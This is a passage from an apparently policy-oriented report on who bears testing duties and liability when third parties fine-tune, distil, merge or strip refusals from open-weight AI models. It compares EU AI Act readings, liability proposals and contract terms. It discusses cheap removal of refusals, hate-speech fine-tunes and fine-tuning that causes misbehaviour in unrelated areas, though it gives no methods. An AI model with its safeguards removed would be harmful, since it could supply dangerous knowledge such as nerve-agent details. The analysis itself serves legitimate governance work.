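| Removing safeguards by changing the weights | Significant | Compelling measures to reduce the risk |
| Distillation | New model | No exception given |

Some modifications fit more than one row of the taxonomy. s1 fine-tuned Qwen for $21 on 1,000 answers written by a Google model. That is brief fine-tuning, so it might be minor, but it is also distillation, which would make the modifier the provider of an entirely new model. The taxonomy also has no row for merging.

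Hacker and Holweg argue that writing only code does not make a model narrow, since code runs hospitals, banks and power grids. They would count as narrow only much more limited tools, such as one that corrects syntax. On that view, Cursor could not avoid the rules for general-purpose models by pointing out that it had trained Composer 2 only on code.

### How the scan would decide a cheap but dangerous fine-tune

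Hacker and Holweg give the example of an organisation that takes a model with systemic risk and fine-tunes it on hate speech from the forum 4chan. If only original providers had duties, nobody would have to assess the resulting chatbot, because the original provider did not do the fine-tuning and a hateful chatbot is not a high-risk system under the AI Act.

Their test would decide the $130 removal of refusals in three steps:

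1. The modification used a hundred-thousandth of the base model's compute, so it does not meet the one-third criterion.
2. The scan considers who could suffer if the model answered requests it used to refuse. If the base model knows a lot about biological weapons, the possible harm is extreme and hard to detect in time.
3. This is a major increase in risk, so the modifier becomes a provider despite the low compute.

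The duties then depend on the kind of risk that increases. An increase in ordinary risks, such as false statements about real people, would trigger only the basic provider duties. An increase in systemic risk would add the systemic-risk duties. A fine-tune of the same size on carefully chosen industrial data would normally trigger neither set.

The scan works well here because the danger is obvious from what the modifier set out to do. It would work less well for a merge of four harmless fine-tunes that turned out to have a dangerous ability, since none of the four would suggest a problem. Hacker and Holweg cite research showing that narrow fine-tuning can make a model misbehave in unrelated areas. That is a good argument against relying on compute, but it also means a review on paper can miss the problem. A short automated test of the finished model would make the scan much more reliable.

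Their standard for a significant increase in risk also needs tightening. They would treat a modification as significant if it substantially increases any relevant risk, but as minor if it improves several risks that matter most for the intended purpose and worsens only one. If a hospital's fine-tuning made a model more accurate and less biased, but also more willing to explain how to make toxins, the modification would seem to fit both descriptions. Better medical answers would not protect anyone from poisoning, so the increase in severe risk should take priority.

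In the longer term, Hacker and Holweg want lawmakers to match a modifier's duties to the significance of the modification, instead of imposing either full provider duties or none. Significant modifications would require a proportionate risk evaluation before release, while minor ones would require only the scan and some documentation. Small companies could use templates and follow established codes of conduct.

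### Federated compliance

Hacker and Holweg use the term "federated compliance" for a system in which each company tests and documents its own part. The original provider tests the base model under general conditions and publishes the results. The modifier repeats the same tests on the modified model, examines any differences, and adds tests for its intended use.

Comparing the two sets of results helps establish who caused a fault. In one example, a company fine-tunes a model to assess applications for car insurance, and the modified model discriminates against some customers. If the base model discriminates in the same way, the original provider is responsible. If only the modified model does, the company's training data probably caused the fault. If the base model and the training data both contributed, the provider and the company may both be liable.

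Hacker and Holweg propose a voluntary archive of unmodified base models to make the comparison possible. Lawmakers could presume that an original provider that had not deposited a copy was at fault unless it showed otherwise. The archive would matter most for closed models, because anyone can keep a copy of open weights.

The comparison could mislead when a modifier removes refusals. Suppose the base model contains the information needed to make a nerve agent but refuses to give it, and the modified model gives it. Testing both as released would put the whole blame on the modifier, although the information came from the original provider's training data. A fairer comparison would include a version of the base model from which the provider had removed refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Hacker and Holweg do accept that providers can be liable for failing to guard against foreseeable alteration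 or misuse.

### Who pays for the harm

Liability law has to settle who pays for harm, because safety duties do not compensate anyone. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must adopt into national law by December 2026, covers software and AI. Under the directive, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it is also liable as a manufacturer, except for defects unrelated to the modification. Hacker and Holweg want the directive and the AI Act to use the same threshold for modifications, so that anyone who becomes a new provider under the Act also becomes a new manufacturer under the directive.

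The directive covers death, injury, and damage to consumers' property or data. Other harms mostly fall under national law. A victim of defamation usually has to prove fault, which is difficult when two companies each know only part of how the model was developed. Liability for discrimination does not depend on fault, but Hacker and Holweg point out that the EU's anti-discrimination directives do not specify which company in an AI supply chain is liable.

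Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, argues that courts and lawmakers should stop treating fine-tuning as an ordinary way of using a model. Zhang calls it "capability reconfiguration", because it changes how a model behaves and what risks it poses. The proposed liability rule has five elements:

- responsibility depends on who has the ability to control the change;
- the modifier has a duty of care throughout the fine-tuning process;
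- separate rules govern liability for the data;
- an objective standard determines which new capabilities were foreseeable; and
- the modifier must disclose risks and keep records.

The objective standard would improve on a rule that depends on what the modifier knew. A company that trained a model heavily on code could not excuse itself by saying it never thought about hacking if a reasonable developer would have. Zhang also warns of "capability spillover", which describes well what happened when Moonshot's general training made Kimi better at exploiting software flaws.

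The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, wrote the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026) as a model bill for US states. The bill keeps the original developer liable unless the developer proves that someone else's alteration caused the harm and that it could not reasonably have foreseen the resulting change in the model. Routine fine-tuning does not count as such an alteration, and neither does any modification that the developer should have known its release would enable.

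That last condition removes almost all of the exception for open weights. Anyone who publishes weights knows that people will remove the refusals, so the developer would remain liable when they do, though it might escape liability for an unusual merge. The bill also requires courts to consider whether the developer tested for the removal of safeguards, so tests like OpenAI's could help in its defence.

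The bill makes developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable if the model was defective and each was a proximate cause of the harm. Suppose a court awards $1 million and finds the modifier 80% responsible and the original developer 20%. If the modifier is bankrupt, the victim can collect the full amount from the developer, which is left with a worthless $800,000 claim against the modifier. Joint liability protects victims, but it gives developers a strong reason not to publish weights.

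The bill can also make modifiers liable. It defines a frontier model by its potential to cause serious harm, including abilities gained through fine-tuning, and treats any developer that materially enhances such a model as another manufacturer. This is a capability trigger for liability, and it could apply to a very small modifier.

Liability alone gives small modifiers a weak incentive to be careful. Suppose someone with $20,000 releases a model that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $100 million of harm:

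expected harm = 0.001 × $100 million = $100,000

expected liability = 0.001 × $20,000 = $20

Society would benefit from spending up to $100,000 to remove the risk, but the modifier has only $20 at stake. Ramakrishnan (2026, *Yale Journal on Regulation*) concludes that liability after the fact is inadequate on its own for frontier AI and "in certain respects perverse". He calls for government bodies or neutral experts to check developers' work in advance. The same reasoning suggests that a rule like Zhang's would work better alongside a duty to test before release.

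### Four principles for grey areas

In *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2026) proposes dividing duties according to principles rather than a threshold. Responsibility should depend on who controls the relevant part of the model, who can foresee the harm, who can prevent it, and who benefits. The table applies these principles to three cases from earlier sections.

| Principle | A hobbyist removes refusals | Composer 2 | A merge of four fine-tunes |
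|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Hobbyist | Cursor | Person merging |
| Foreseeability | Both sides | Mostly Cursor | Hardly anyone |
| Benefit | Original provider, if wider use helps it | Mostly Cursor | Hardly anyone |
| Capability | Original provider | Both sides | Original provider |

All four principles give Cursor a large share of the responsibility. For the hobbyist, control and capability lead to opposite conclusions, and Teichmann does not rank them. He suggests a sensible division for a small company that fine-tunes an open model for a niche use. The company would document the model's limits and test it for that use, while the original provider would remain responsible for fundamental improvements.

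Teichmann also thinks that releasing the weights shifts the burden to whoever deploys the model, because the provider has given up control. This is reasonable for uses nobody could have predicted, but less convincing for the removal of refusals, which the provider could foresee while it still had full control and chose to publish anyway.

### What contracts can and cannot shift

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) states that under the EU rules a modifier that meets the one-third criterion becomes the provider, but that below this threshold neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who must make sure that the modified model complies. Orrick infers that the original provider remains responsible, even for changes it did not make, except perhaps where the modifier releases the model under its own name.

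Hacker and Holweg disagree. They think it makes no sense to give the original provider duties for someone else's fine-tuning, which the provider often will not know about. Their objection is persuasive for open-weight models. For example, on Orrick's reading, Alibaba might have to keep its training summary up to date for about 170,000 Qwen derivatives.

A modifier has no duty under the Act to tell the original provider what it changed, so Orrick recommends that providers get this information by contract. A provider can require a customer to report modifications, supply documentation and allow audits. It can also limit the kinds of fine-tuning, charge for updating its own paperwork, and make the customer repay any fine that results from the customer's breach.

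These terms suit a commercial relationship between companies that know each other, like the one between Moonshot, Fireworks and Cursor. They are much less useful for open weights. A provider that insisted on audits and repayment could lose the EU's open-source exemption, which allows only proportionate safety restrictions.

Contracts also cannot change who owes a duty to the regulator, except where the law allows it. Otherwise, they can only settle who bears the cost afterwards, and a promise to repay a €15 million fine is worth little from a start-up with €200,000 in the bank. A contract between two companies does not stop an injured outsider from suing either of them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) adds that recording a company as the owner of a finished system does not by itself make it responsible for layers it cannot control.

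Like SB 1047, the Future of Life Institute's bill would restrict these contracts further. It would void any promise to cover a frontier developer's liability under the bill, because developers often push liability onto smaller companies that can do little to test the model. Courts could still divide the cost between the companies according to what each contributed.

### Anonymous and foreign modifiers

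Suppose someone using a pseudonym removes the refusals from a Chinese open-weight model and uploads the result to a US hosting site. A person in Germany then uses it to cause serious harm. The modifier is clearly responsible but may be impossible to find. Tse and colleagues note that providers of open weights cannot trace misuse to its source, and that one modified copy can spread to many users.

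Rules that apply only to the modifier achieve little here, because the uploader will not register, keep records or pay damages. Duties on the original provider still help, because the provider can test the model or remove dangerous knowledge before anyone else has the weights. Enforcing those duties may be difficult if the provider is abroad, although the EU can threaten to restrict a large company's access to the EU market.

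The hosting site is often the easiest party to reach. Hacker and Holweg would give hosts duties similar to those of online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act, such as providing ways to report dangerous content and acting on it. They also cite a 2013 German ruling on Google's search suggestions, which held that Google had to act once it knew a suggestion was defamatory. A similar rule for models would not require hosts to inspect millions of uploads, but it would usually apply only after people had started downloading a dangerous model.

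The Future of Life Institute's bill would go further and let victims sue commercial hosts as distributors. It would apply whenever a resident of the state suffered harm, wherever the developer was based. But victims who win a case against a foreign developer may not be paid if it has no assets in the country. They would then have a strong reason to sue the host, which might protect itself by removing thousands of harmless models.

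A milder measure would make modified models easier to trace. Williams and colleagues describe an EU food rule that requires each business to know where its products came from and whom it supplied them to. A host could trace where a model came from by requiring uploaders to name their base model. Tracking who receives a model is unrealistic for open weights, since people can copy them without telling anyone.

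### The proposals compared

The table shows what each approach implies for these questions.

| Approach | Who must test | Who pays for harm | If the modifier is anonymous or abroad | Is the original provider released? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Original provider, and some modifiers | Left to ordinary liability law | The original provider's duties still help | No |
| Hacker and Holweg | Each for its own part | Whoever caused the fault, or both | Duties for hosts, and criminal law | Usually, if the base model lacks the fault |
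| Zhang | Modifier, as part of its duty of care | Whoever could control the change | Little effect unless someone can find the modifier | To the extent that it lacked control |
| Teichmann | Original provider in general, modifier for its own use | Depends on control and foreseeability | The burden falls on whoever deploys the model | Partly, if the weights are open |
| Future of Life Institute | Mainly the original developer | Any company in the chain that was a proximate cause | Victims can sue the developer, host or deployer | Only if it proves an unforeseeable alteration caused the harm |
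| Contracts, as Orrick describes them | Whoever agrees to | Companies can shift costs between themselves | No effect | No, but it may recover its costs |

The proposals disagree most sharply about whether a modifier's action releases the original provider. Hacker and Holweg's approach is fairer when the modifier adds something new, such as biased data. The Future of Life Institute's is better suited to cases where the modifier removes refusals, because the original provider supplied the dangerous ability and could predict the modification. A law could combine them by releasing the provider only from the effects of changes that reasonable testing before release would not have revealed.

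### Small modifiers

There is a good case for exempting most small modifiers. Few people use their models, and they rarely have lawyers or safety specialists. Heavy duties could drive them out of the market and leave it to large companies. A regulator would also struggle to check every modifier, and safety reports written by people without the expertise might be worthless. In March 2025, Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified cases in which a modifier had caused concrete harm, although they noted that it is hard to prove a modification was the cause.

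But a modifier's size is a poor guide to how dangerous its model is. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that the modifications that matter most fall below the EU's threshold, where the regulator does not see them. If the law also releases the original provider, as in the 4chan example, nobody has to test the model, document it or respond when something goes wrong. The people who could be harmed have no say in this and usually no way to know about it.

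A small duty for everyone who publishes a modified model would avoid most of this conflict. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) recommends at least a spot-check of key safety scenarios after any fine-tuning, however minor it seems. The modifier would also record what it changed and which parts of the original safety documentation still apply. An automated check could cost about as much as the $11 test battery described earlier, and a hosting site could run it at upload, even for anonymous users.

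A hobbyist who got a poor result could withdraw the model, or send the result to the original provider or regulator and wait for advice before publishing, rather than be responsible for a full systemic-risk assessment. Someone who published anyway, or who had removed the safeguards on purpose, would have a much weaker case for being spared that responsibility.
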